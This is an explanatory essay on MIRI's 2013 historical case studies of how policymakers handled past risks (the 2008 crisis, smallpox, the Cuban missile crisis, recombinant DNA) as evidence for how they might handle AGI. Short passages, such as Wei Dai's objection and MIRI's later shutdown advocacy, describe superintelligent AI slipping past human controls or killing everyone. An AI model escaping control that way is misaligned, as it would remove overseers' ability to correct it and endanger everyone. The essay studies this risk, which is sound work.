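# How well will policymakers handle AGI? The 2013 MIRI case studies by Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick

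## The question MIRI asked in 2013 and how it set about answering it

MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, a blog post of 12 September 2013, summarises research on how governments had dealt with earlier risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Jonah Sinick, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell, did the research. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the post while he headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. Of the cases Sinick examined, the 2008 financial crisis seemed the most instructive, and it gave a small reason to fear that policymakers would handle AGI badly. Muehlhauser drew no confident conclusion from so little evidence.

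For the post, Sinick examined climate change, the 2008 financial crisis, geomagnetic storms (which can damage satellites and power grids) and the eradication of smallpox. He took a much quicker look at cyberwarfare, the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genes from different organisms, appear only on a list of cases for later. People often remember the post as a study of nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and climate change, possibly because Muehlhauser had listed those three first in an earlier post asking readers for historical analogies.

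MIRI wanted to know how much effort the risks of AGI deserved compared with other concerns, which depends on what would happen without the extra effort. As Sinick had explained in a comment on the earlier post, if people will by default do about as well as anyone could hope, further work cannot reduce the danger by much. But in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), Muehlhauser worried that the people in charge would not find the problem fashionable until AI was only a few decades away, leaving too little time for the mathematics of making it safe. A small group that started early could then do work that no government would do in time, but if he was wrong, the same money might do more good on one of the alternatives he listed, such as better technological forecasting.

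MIRI had already acted on its pessimistic guess before Sinick used history to check it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a meeting that October, Muehlhauser explained that he had moved his own focus from strategy to technical research at the start of the year, partly because he thought nobody else would do the technical work.

### The argument for hope

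Earlier in 2013, Muehlhauser had put the question to readers of the discussion site LessWrong in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He wrote of "elites", which includes corporate leaders as well as policymakers. He first listed reasons for concern: clever people said unreasonable things about AI safety, many who had thought AI was imminent had not taken safety seriously, elites had mishandled the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and AI might arrive suddenly. He then sketched the best case he could for optimism, crediting its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher on AI risk. He said that he did not endorse the argument himself and that Shulman might not endorse its details.

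The argument starts from the claim that elites will probably take safety measures if AI is preceded by visible signals, meaning evidence, plain to non-specialists, that powerful AI is near or dangerous. In support, Muehlhauser cited governments' effective measures against asteroids and the large resources they devoted to climate change. He added that people have selfish reasons, both personal and tribal, to reduce AI risk that they may not have to cut emissions, and that information becomes more widely available over time.

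The next claim is that such signals are likely. New ideas in AI often need years of incremental tweaking before they work. Performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly improved along smooth curves. Tests of human-level performance shape public perception, and they should become more frequent and broader as AI approaches. Observers could also track how well AI systems improve themselves. If somebody succeeds in building AI, AI researchers at the time will probably understand why.

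These two claims imply that elites will probably take safety measures. The last premise is that the measures will be enough. Leaders can find the best expert opinion with simple rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The easiest AI designs to build may be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust. Developers can use early AI systems to help solve the safety problems of later ones. Arms races are a danger but are "not insurmountable".

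The post cites climate change as a failure in its grounds for concern and as a success in its argument for hope. Both readings are fair, because governments have spent a great deal on the problem but have not solved it. That record supports the premise that elites will act but undermines the premise that their action will be enough.

Muehlhauser took little comfort from the argument because he thought elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%, and expected the safety measures to be insufficient. Each reason casts doubt on a different premise, and the argument needs all three premises. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all three would hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, though things might still go well some other way. A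 10% chance of no signals would weaken the argument only modestly by comparison, so most of Muehlhauser's pessimism has to rest on his view of how people in power behave. A study of past policymaking can provide evidence about that behavior, but very little about whether AI will give warning.

One reader asked whether the signals had already come, since machines outdid people at many tasks. Another took the phrase to mean signals of danger, which is a stricter test. A third worried that visible signs would appear only when little time remained for basic research. Another commenter asked whether AI would turn out to resemble ozone-depleting chemicals, carbon dioxide or hacking. Governments could ban the chemicals cheaply. Cutting carbon dioxide is simple in principle but very expensive. Everyone wants a solution to hacking but nobody has one, and if AI is like that, the willingness of elites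 to act would not help much.

The cryptographer Wei Dai made a related objection, arguing that AGI could end badly even if the signals are visible and elites respond to them. Rewards and punishments, trade and legal institutions may well control AI systems of human ability or below, he argued, but fail against anything far more intelligent. Their early success would lull elites into deploying ever more capable systems. Methods that also work on those systems would require answers to hard philosophical questions, and even an effort as large as the Manhattan Project could not produce those answers faster.

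### What people expected in June 2013

On 15 June Muehlhauser followed up with *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that he and two MIRI interns had found. His own answer to the question was now "probably not". He warned that the sample didn't represent any particular group, and a reader said it leaned heavily towards people close to MIRI. The collection is useful mainly for the reasons people gave for their opinions.

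The economist James Miller expected competition to make people less cautious. If the American and Chinese militaries both want superhuman AI, each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, even when both know that haste might destroy the world. Paul Christiano, who thought elites would probably cope, expected years of notice before AI arrived. He also expected developers to meet control problems in rising order of difficulty, so that each would resemble a slightly easier one they had already faced, and to have strong economic reasons to improve control whenever it was unsatisfactory. Miller and Christiano disagree less about human nature than about whether developers will get to practise on easier problems or may have only one attempt.

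Sinick was among the optimists. He thought elites would handle AI risk about as well as human limitations allow, and he gave five reasons:

- People had proved better at averting disaster than he would have expected. Armies had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed, and assassinations of political leaders were rare.
- An AI catastrophe would harm people now alive, so even those who care nothing for the far future would want to prevent it.
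- The most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and increasingly so.
- Information about AI's dangers was easier to come by than at the time of the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 meeting that launched the field, and would become easier still.
- Society could check risks more thoroughly than in the 1940s, when, he believed, the builders of the atomic bomb had dismissed the possibility of igniting the atmosphere without much double-checking.

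He also clarified that handling a risk nearly optimally does not mean the risk is low. For example, humanity might recognise that AI would almost certainly be fatal and ban it, but the ban might still fail at some point in the next 10,000 years.

Commenters disputed several of these reasons. Some listed near-misses from the Cold War, and one suggested survivorship bias, since people can only look back on histories they survived. Sinick acknowledged the near-misses but maintained that the outcome was still better than he would have guessed. One reader called the story about the atmosphere a myth and cited a careful Los Alamos report. Another replied that the report dates from August 1946, a year after the first explosions, though physicists had done calculations beforehand. Commenters objected most to the claim about rational leaders. One argued that skill at gaining power in one field is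 poor evidence of judgement about AI, and another that politicians gain by sincerely believing the foolish things they have to say. Sinick narrowed the claim to rationality in running a country. He expected concern about AI to spread from scientists to political leaders' advisers well before AI was imminent.

Sinick, whom MIRI asked to examine the record, began more hopeful than Muehlhauser. A discouraging finding from him therefore deserves slightly more weight than the same finding from Muehlhauser would, though it is still one person's reading.

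### How Sinick and Muehlhauser worked

MIRI asked Sinick to look at how policymakers had handled events that resembled the arrival of AGI in some respects. He and Muehlhauser worked out in conversation what counted as a resemblance. The investigations were short. Sinick based his view of the financial crisis on one book, Alan Blinder's *After the Music Stopped*, and for the ozone layer he summarised the first 100 pages of another. Muehlhauser called the financial crisis investigation "shallow" and the ozone investigation "very shallow".

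Two decisions made up for some of this. First, MIRI committed in advance to publishing the whole email exchange with minor editing, as Sinick had done at GiveWell with research on insecticide-treated bed nets. Such a commitment makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient case, and it lets readers see how much work went into each judgement. Second, MIRI published after only a few cases, so that readers could say whether the project was worth continuing and how to improve it. On LessWrong, one reader replied that the invention of nuclear weapons was overwhelmingly the best case to study, and another asked why the World Wars were missing. In February 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed the previous year's strategy research in MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

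In a companion project, MIRI had Sinick use the same method to study past attempts to plan decades ahead, including Svante Arrhenius's early work on global warming and Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation. MIRI again published early and drew no confident conclusions.

The emails from that project in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) give some idea of how far to trust a first look. On 22 June 2013, Sinick sent assessments of four historical cases in under two and a half hours. One was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resource depletion. He noted that its authors were all about 31 or younger, said he thought they had missed the obvious point that people can substitute one resource for another, and declared the case complete. Muehlhauser objected that Sinick had not checked whether the book's analysis was actually wrong. Sinick then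 read it and, as MIRI reported, changed his mind, finding that the book discussed substitution at length, qualified its claims carefully and made no significant prediction that had failed. A closer look could easily reverse the assessment of any case in the 2013 post that rests on one book or part of one.

### The six criteria

Muehlhauser and Sinick needed a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to AGI's arrival to support a prediction about it. They listed six features of AGI's arrival and reasoned that a historical case sharing most of them would probably be informative.

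1. AGI may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time. Policymakers would have no date by which to be ready.
2. The world may have very limited experience with AGI when it becomes a threat. Central banks can study earlier financial crises, and nobody can study earlier AGIs.
3. A good outcome may require solving a difficult global coordination problem, a situation in which all would gain if all acted but each has reason to leave the action to others. Miller's two militaries, each unwilling to be the one that slows down, face a problem of this kind.
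4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance. A government that responded energetically once the danger was plain could still be too late.
5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem, because a disaster would reach them as well as everyone else.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people across the world. This is a test of scale, and it excludes dangers whose worst case is far smaller.

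The summary doesn't weight the criteria or set a threshold, so how much a case resembles AGI remains a matter of judgement. The first four criteria describe what would make AGI hard to handle, while the fifth describes something that should make it easier. The fifth also greatly affects how to interpret a past failure. A government's neglect of a danger that falls mainly on poor people abroad is weak evidence of how it would treat a danger to its own members. Neglect of a danger that did threaten them is a much stronger sign that it would handle AGI badly.

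But the fifth criterion is a disputable claim about AGI, and readers of Muehlhauser's earlier post had already disputed it. One called the underlying idea obviously false, arguing that whoever is cautious gives up money, pride and the chance of publishing first, while the harm from recklessness falls on the whole world, just as with carbon emissions. Another replied that AI differs from climate change because, if it turns out to be a problem at all, it will probably kill you and your family. The first commenter answered that many people do not believe this about AI, that those who gain from disbelief will go on disbelieving, and that even people told of a danger to themselves do not reliably change their behaviour, giving the example of a colleague who rode a motorcycle. The other commenter granted the point and said it needed more thought.

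Muehlhauser's survey contains the same disagreement. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, argued that people have a shared reason to cooperate because nobody profits if AI kills everyone, whereas somebody would have profited from a German atomic bomb. Miller drew the opposite lesson from the same fact. He imagined a racehorse with poor odds and supposed that the world would end if she lost. A gambler should bet everything on her, because the lost money wouldn't matter if the world ended. An investor in dangerous AI is in the same position if the project will go ahead with or without his money. He dies in the bad outcome either way, so his investment changes only what he earns in the good one.

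Salamon's argument works best for someone whose decision could prevent the disaster, and a head of government is more likely to be in that position than a single investor. It also requires that the person believe in the danger. The fifth criterion assumes that policymakers would come to believe in it, but whether they would was a large part of what Sinick's case studies were supposed to find out.

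## The cases examined in 2013 and what was concluded from them

### The 2008 financial crisis

MIRI's post relies mainly on the financial crisis. Sinick's source for it was a book by Alan Blinder, an economist who had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for a year and a half under President Clinton. Blinder traced the recession to seven main causes. Prices of houses and some securities had risen too high, and the whole economy had borrowed too much. Regulation was lax, partly because of gaps in the law and partly because regulators did their jobs poorly. Mortgage lenders behaved disgracefully. Financial firms built a tangle of unregulated securities and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on that of something else) on the bad mortgages, and the agencies that rate the safety of investments helped them. Pay schemes at many firms gave people strong incentives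 to take enormous risks.

The financial crisis only partly resembles AGI's arrival on the six criteria. It was a surprise, though Muehlhauser noted that this is almost true by definition and that financial crises recur with some regularity. The world had plenty of experience with such crises, and this one was new only in degree. Preventing it would have required coordination within one country, while AGI may require global coordination. Muehlhauser still thought the analogy fairly strong on this point, because many different kinds of actors were responsible for the crisis. Sinick had not looked deeply enough to tell whether prevention would have taken a lot of careful advance work.

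Personal incentives were mixed. Almost nobody's life was at stake, and some of the key figures collected large bonuses, but officials had reputations to protect and a crisis hurts many interest groups. Muehlhauser placed the crisis well below AI risk in scale, but closer to it than the other risks Sinick had looked at. That ranking is odd if those risks include the Cuban missile crisis, which could have ended in nuclear war.

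Sinick called the poor decisions that led to the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal with AI risk successfully. He gave three reasons. The damage was not trivial even compared with that of an AI disaster, at least if one ignores future generations. The crisis hurt a very broad range of people, apparently including many of those in power, who still failed to see the problem, coordinate and prevent it. Finally, the causes of this failure could recur with AI.

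He identified two such causes. The first was overconfidence and neglect of tail risk, meaning unlikely but extremely bad outcomes. His example was Brooksley Born, who headed the US regulator of futures trading in the late 1990s and warned about excessive borrowing. Larry Summers, then a senior Treasury official, and others ignored her. The second was that no existing agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick guessed that officials assumed somebody else could take care of them. In *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, similarly described a complex and fragmented system of regulators. They thought that gaps and weaknesses in it had played an important role in the crisis.

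Sinick recognised that this second cause, the bystander effect, predicts neglect of AI risk only if people in power think the risk to themselves is small. Somebody who thinks AI will probably kill him has reason to act if nobody else does, but somebody who thinks he is in little danger can agree that the problem needs attention and still leave the work to others. Overconfidence could lead people in power to think they are in little danger, which makes the story about Born the more important part of Sinick's case.

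Sinick also mentioned the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using it and bears only a little of the damage. This problem does not depend on the same condition. A banker who is certain that a crash is coming may keep lending, because stopping would cost him his bonus and would not prevent the crash. James Miller's investor in dangerous AI reasons the same way. There is more reason to hope that a regulator who believes a warning will act than that such a banker will, because a regulator can make others hold back too.

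On LessWrong, where Muehlhauser also posted the summary, a reader pointed out another similarity. People were making money before the crash and did not want the boom to end, and programs that come close to AGI will also be very profitable. The boom had drawn in people with technical skills who might otherwise have worked on reducing the risk. The six criteria don't cover this, because the fifth concerns only people's incentives to avert a disaster, not the money they make before it happens. Another reader recommended research that attributes the crisis mainly to over-optimism about house prices. If that is right, stronger personal incentives might not have helped much, because people who expected prices to keep rising would not have seen a disaster to prevent.

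Suppose someone starts with even odds that policymakers will mishandle AGI, and thinks a failure like that of 2008 is 1.5 times as likely if they will mishandle it as if they won't. Learning of the 2008 failure should then move their odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. But the real change should be smaller, because MIRI chose the case knowing how it had turned out. Muehlhauser had already listed the crisis among the failures of elites in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, three months before the results came out. Crises that regulators head off attract little notice and rarely become case studies, so Sinick's reading couldn't show how often policymakers fail, though it could show why they failed in 2008.

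Sinick also counted only the failure to prevent the crisis, not the government's response to it. According to GAO, at the peak of the crisis the federal government provided financial institutions with hundreds of billions of dollars in capital and over a trillion dollars in emergency loans. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created a council to address risks to the stability of the financial system. This response gives some support to the argument for hope, which claims that leaders act once the signals are plain. Whether they would act soon enough on AGI depends on how much work must be done in advance, a criterion Sinick left open for the financial crisis.

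### Climate change, geomagnetic storms and smallpox

MIRI set climate change aside for two reasons. Its harms fall mostly on disadvantaged people in poor countries, so policymakers have much less personal incentive to prevent them than to prevent harm from AGI. The harms also seemed much smaller than AGI's. Muehlhauser's middle estimate of the harm to the poorest people was about 20% of GDP per year, and he argued that economic growth would reduce the impact, since losing a given amount matters less to people who have more. He quoted the economist Indur Goklany's estimate that warming would cause only 13% of deaths from hunger, malaria and extreme weather through 2085.

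Goklany's percentage covers only three causes of death, and 13% of a large number can still be a great many people. But the decision to set climate change aside does not depend much on the exact figures. Even if the loss to the poorest were 40% of GDP instead of 20%, it would be far less severe than everyone dying, and it would still fall mainly on people other than policymakers.

The treatment of extreme outcomes is more doubtful. Muehlhauser accepted that only climate change's tail risk could offer a useful comparison with AGI. He argued that few credentialed scientists would expect even 95th-percentile warming by 2100 to do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable. He also quoted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, as saying that human activity has virtually no chance of causing a runaway greenhouse effect like that of Venus.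 But there is a one in 20 chance of warming beyond the 95th percentile, and a runaway greenhouse effect is only one way for things to go very badly. By contrast, Sinick thought a chance of about 1% was enough to count against the people in charge during the Cuban missile crisis.

Geomagnetic storms are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field, and large ones, like the Carrington Event of 1859, are infrequent. Sinick found estimates of the expected loss ranging from $30 million to $30 billion a year, which comes to between $1.5 billion and $1.5 trillion over 50 years. Muehlhauser compared this with the roughly $13 trillion that Americans lost in the 2008 financial crisis, which he treated as roughly a once-in-50-years event. On these numbers, the crisis cost at least eight or nine times as much as storms, and he concluded that storms were too small to be like AGI.

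The $13 trillion is a high estimate. GAO put the losses between a few trillion dollars and more than $10 trillion. Americans for Financial Reform (2015), an advocacy group, explained that the $13 trillion figure comes from a benchmark based on past crises, some of which had cost 100% or more of a year's output. A loss of $3 trillion would be only twice the higher estimate for 50 years of storms.

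An average also hides the size of any single disaster. An expected loss of $30 billion a year could mean one $3 trillion storm a century, and policymakers who ignored such a storm would be neglecting a tail risk much as Summers did. Storms are still a much smaller danger than AGI, but the comparison with the financial crisis doesn't show that we can learn nothing from how governments handle storms.

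Smallpox is the clearest success among the cases. The disease had killed more than 500 million people over several millennia and was still killing about two million a year in 1966. A global campaign eradicated it in 1979. The case meets the criterion of scale and involved difficult global coordination. Countries already free of the disease had a reason to help, because eradication would let them stop vaccinating. The United States alone spent about $100 million on routine smallpox vaccinations in 1968.

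The smallpox eradication campaign is a poor analogy for AGI in its timing, since smallpox had existed for thousands of years before the campaign began. Nobody had eradicated a disease before, but several countries had eliminated smallpox within their own borders, so the campaign had successes to copy. Most of the preparatory work was also complete before it began. Muehlhauser thought the case had little to do with AGI, and the difference in incentives is a reason to agree. A country that fought smallpox at home benefited even if its neighbours were slow to act, whereas a country that holds back on AGI may fall behind.

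### Three brief looks

Sinick drew the post's most pessimistic conclusion from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Policymakers appeared to have made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. Sinick found it hard to say how likely nuclear war had been, but argued that even a chance of about 1% would count against elites' ability to handle AI. If an all-out war would have killed 200 million people, an illustrative figure, a 1% chance of war meant two million expected deaths, about as many as smallpox caused in a year. The leaders also had strong personal reasons to avoid such a war, so weak incentives cannot excuse their decisions the way they might excuse poor decisions on climate change.

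The 1% does not settle the matter alone, because one would also need to know how much of the danger came from the leaders' mistakes and how much would have existed under any leaders. In June, Sinick had been impressed that armies had used only two nuclear weapons, but now he counted a nuclear near-miss against the leaders. The two judgements are compatible if leaders often make bad decisions that usually don't lead to disaster. Muehlhauser warned readers not to take the conclusion too seriously, and he wrote in his list of main results that the case needs more study before MIRI could offer even initial thoughts.

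The case of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, was more encouraging. From what Sinick had read, policymakers may have solved a global problem surprisingly quickly, though people dispute whether they acted promptly enough. Muehlhauser thought the case deserved more investigation, but unfortunately MIRI stopped there. This was the best candidate for a success against a new global danger, and Sinick gave it less attention than a well-known failure, which probably makes the evidence in the post look gloomier.

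Sinick reached no conclusion about cyberwarfare. Experts disagreed considerably about what the risks were and how large they were, and he would have needed dozens of hours to form a well-informed view.

### What the choice of cases left out

The table compares five of the cases with the six criteria. An asterisk marks a judgement that Muehlhauser did not make in the post. Chlorofluorocarbons and cyberwarfare are missing because he wrote too little about them.

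| Criterion | 2008 crisis | Climate change | Geomagnetic storms | Smallpox | Cuban missile crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unpredictable timing | Partly | Partly* | Yes* | No | Yes* |
| 2. Very limited experience | Mostly no | Yes* | Partly* | Partly | Yes* |
| 3. Difficult global coordination | Partly (national) | Yes* | Unclear* | Yes, but of a different kind | Partly* |
| 4. Much work in advance | Unknown | Yes* | Yes* | Partly | Unclear* |
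| 5. Strong personal incentives | Partly | Weak | Unclear* | Partly (savings for nations) | Yes |
| 6. Global stakes | Partly | Much smaller | Much smaller | Yes | Yes |

Climate change does well on the first four criteria, and storms meet some of them. Muehlhauser excluded storms only because of their scale, and scale was one of his two reasons for excluding climate change. He did not describe what governments had done about either danger, although that was what MIRI wanted to learn.

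If storms are too small to compare with AGI because they cost a ninth as much as the financial crisis, the crisis is too small as well. Americans for Financial Reform cited Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who thought the crisis might cost the world between $60 trillion and $200 trillion, or one to five times a year's output. A disaster that killed everyone would end production permanently. Almost nothing in history would pass a test of scale applied consistently, and people disagree about how close the few events that might pass, such as a near-miss with nuclear war, came to disaster.

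A smaller case can still be informative, depending on why people failed. If they failed because they had little to lose, as may be true of climate change, higher stakes should improve their behaviour. If they failed because they did not believe the warning, higher stakes won't help until they do. In Sinick's account of Born, people did not believe the warning, so the case has some bearing on AGI despite the difference in scale. Neglect of a minor danger might not be a failure of either kind, because a government with larger problems may be right to spend little on it.

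The difficulty of the problem also matters. Failure at an easy task is more worrying than failure at a hard one, and success at an easy task is only mildly encouraging. Countries could eliminate smallpox at home before trying to eradicate it worldwide. If AGI allows no such practice, even many successes like smallpox would offer limited reassurance.

Readers on LessWrong objected mainly to what was missing. One reader called the invention of nuclear weapons overwhelmingly the best case because the weapons came from a fundamental new scientific insight, raised fears of human extinction, promised large benefits as well as harms, and gave whoever built them first a very large advantage in less than a year. The reader added that a country could develop them in secret and that historians have extensive records of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. The reader conceded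 that the world was already at war, which gave policymakers a different outlook and different incentives. Secrecy and the advantage of being first matter in any race for AGI, but neither is among the six criteria.

The LessWrong post *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* later used the same history to argue for pessimism. It describes a future technology whose first use kills hundreds of thousands of people, then reveals that the story is about the atomic bomb. After 1945, American leaders had seen what the bomb could do and expected the Soviet Union to need years to copy it. The mathematician John von Neumann urged them to prevent an arms race by threatening to destroy the Soviet Union unless it accepted inspections. According to the post, they neither followed his plan nor found a better one, and the Soviet Union built its bomb in half the time that experts had forecast. The post argues that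 if leaders failed despite such an obvious danger and years of warning, they will probably do worse with AGI. It mentions chlorofluorocarbons only as a minor problem.

Commenters criticized the plan more than the history. One argued that the plan would have meant inspecting research institutions everywhere and destroying anyone who resisted, for as long as nuclear weapons threatened the world. This commenter thought leaders were right to do nothing, even if they did so out of inertia. The author replied that inspectors could concentrate on a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore, and that surviving the Cold War does not prove that doing nothing was the safer choice.

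The commenters found a real weakness in the argument. A government has handled a danger badly only if it could have done better, and an ultimatum that might have started a war is a poor example of doing better. The financial crisis is stronger evidence on this point, because Born warned regulators years before the crash and heeding her would not have risked millions of lives.

The reader who asked about the World Wars pointed out that establishment figures such as the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted the second decades ahead, yet nobody averted it. Muehlhauser had listed "large wars" and the Spanish flu as possible analogies in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* A war that experts foresaw would have been a good test of the argument for hope.

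At the end of the post, MIRI listed seven further cases that it might investigate:

1. The 2003 Iraq War, a case that others took up later in the forum post *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*.
2. How often dictators lose power or their lives because of "unforced errors".
3. Nuclear proliferation.
4. Recombinant DNA.
5. Molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom.
6. Near-Earth objects, such as asteroids that might strike the planet.
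7. Pandemics and potential pandemics, such as HIV and SARS.

The study of dictators would have differed most from the work Sinick had already done. Few people have stronger personal reasons to avoid mistakes than dictators, and there have been enough of them to count how often they still make mistakes. A study of nanotechnology would have been the least useful because, as the reader who favoured studying nuclear weapons noted, it had not happened yet.

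## Later work on the cases left out in 2013

Five months after the post came out, Muehlhauser reviewed the year's research for MIRI and judged that the study of policymakers had taken "only small steps" towards a good test of MIRI's assumptions. Strong tests that took little work had proved hard to find. An in-depth post like this one took between 10 and 60 hours of staff work. He thought researchers should be prepared to do ten PhD theses' worth of work before getting "a 2:1 Bayesian update" on a single strategic question.

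A 2:1 update comes from evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. It moves somebody who started at even odds to 67%, and somebody who thought the claim 80% likely to 89%. If a thesis takes, say, 5,000 hours, ten theses take more than 800 times as long as the MIRI post that took the most time. People probably learn more from their first hours on a neglected question than from later ones, so the post could still have been worth the time. By Muehlhauser's reckoning, though, the factor of 1.5 used earlier for the financial crisis was generous, because two such cases would multiply to 2.25, which is more than a 2:1 update.

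He concluded that MIRI should stop running large strategic projects itself. Instead, it would explain research that people had completed but not written up clearly, interview experts, and describe open questions for graduate students to take on. MIRI did return to two subjects from its 2013 list. Katja Grace, a research assistant there, wrote case studies on recombinant DNA and, more loosely, nuclear proliferation.

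### Where MIRI and Muehlhauser ended up

In 2013, MIRI hoped to do technical work that no government would do in time. By 2024, it had put policy and communications ahead of technical research, and it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

MIRI made this change even though it expected the usual bargaining to reduce most safety legislation to useless compromises. It thought governments would pass strong enough laws only if policymakers understood that misaligned AI more intelligent than people would kill everyone, including the policymakers' own children. MIRI was now trying to make them see the personal stake that was assumed in the fifth of the 2013 criteria. In case policymakers were persuaded late, it also asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the controls on computing power and the procedures they would need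 to halt dangerous development.

One commenter replied that MIRI's arguments were too informal, and made too few testable predictions, to justify shutting down a field. If that is right, a government that ignores MIRI is not handling AI badly. So anyone who grades policymakers has to take a position on how large the danger is.

Muehlhauser moved to Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he led the work on AI governance, as he mentions in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), he wrote that the United States generally regulates too much and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. He made an exception for AI because he thought "ambitious and thoughtful regulation is warranted" when half the experts on a technology see a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.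 This argument is based on what experts believe about AI and doesn't depend on how governments handled smallpox or mortgages.

Muehlhauser had also become more doubtful about learning from the past. In a 2019 study for Open Philanthropy, he examined how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and commissioned a new analysis of old ones. He mainly found that he could learn very little from the record. Many forecasts were too vague to judge right or wrong, such as one from 1964 that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. He also usually had no baseline for comparison, so he could not tell a skilled forecast from an easy one.

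Muehlhauser complained that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient forecasts, while skeptics list a few embarrassing ones. Much the same objection applies to lists of governments' successes and failures, including his own from 2013.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines the February 1975 meeting where scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Grace used published histories and interviewed two of the organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, and the geneticist George Church, who had not attended.

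In 1972, Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria but decided not to after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. A year later, new methods made such combinations much easier. In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists to pause certain experiments, and everyone did, although no law required it. The conference ended the pause and recommended precautions graded by risk. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of this research in the United States, made the precautions a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

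Grace wanted to know whether work on AI safety belongs to a class of efforts that rarely succeed. She took six features of such efforts from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, who had told her what made work on AI safety look unpromising to him. Most describe the people preparing for a danger and what they can do about it, whereas several of the 2013 criteria describe the danger itself and the incentives of those in power. The table gives her findings on Asilomar. It also gives judgements from AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) that summarise her second case study, on a patent the physicist Leó Szilárd filed in 1934.

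| Feature | Asilomar, 1975 | Szilárd's patent, 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is new | Partly, but less so than with AI | Fairly |
| Few respected scientists are concerned | No, leading scientists organised the response | Yes, for at least five years |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The remedy helps only against this danger | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mostly, though it might have encouraged British research |
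| People get little feedback on their efforts | Yes | Yes |
| Action starts 15 years or more ahead | No, the experiments were imminent | Plausibly, though the bomb came after 11 years |

The dangers that worried the scientists at Asilomar turned out to be almost nonexistent, which makes it hard to judge the precautions. Grace imagined a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation. She thought the actual rules would have helped somewhat against a real danger, but could not tell whether they would have helped enough. The scientists also developed strains of *E. coli* that they believed could not survive outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier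 than expected.

It is also unclear whether the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field if the evidence had looked worse. Several of them noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, said he would probably have explained his worries away if his own work had been at stake. Many participants badly wanted to avoid outside regulation, and some believed on principle that nobody should ever constrain science.

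Governments played a smaller part, mostly as a threat. On the last night, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody, which frightened his listeners into producing recommendations the next day. Congress later became interested in banning the research, but Berg thought this interest faded once people saw commercial prospects. No federal regulation followed beyond the funding rules. When MIRI published the report, it pointed out that whether this was a good result depends on whether such research is better left unregulated. Grace did not try to settle that question.

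The recombinant DNA case is relevant to AGI because it shows that a government may let the people who run the experiments set the rules. This turned out well, but the experiments were safe, and Congress could not have known that in 1975.

### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

MIRI announced Grace's second study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, in *New report* (2015). People had cited Szilárd as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk, and Grace set out to check this account. She consulted primary and secondary sources and conducted two interviews. MIRI warned, as it had with the Asilomar study, that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions.

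Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. The patent didn't keep the idea hidden or interest the military in it. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, described to Grace how speculative the idea had been. Nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Szilárd's patent described what would follow if some nuclear reaction released more neutrons than it absorbed, but he did not know of any such reaction and planned to begin his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein called him "half-crank and half-visionary" and thought there had been no good reason in 1934 to believe the idea would work.

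The officials who ignored Szilárd in 1934 therefore look less foolish than they do in popular accounts. A warning can prove correct without having been convincing at the time, and a fair judgment of policymakers has to depend on what they could have known.

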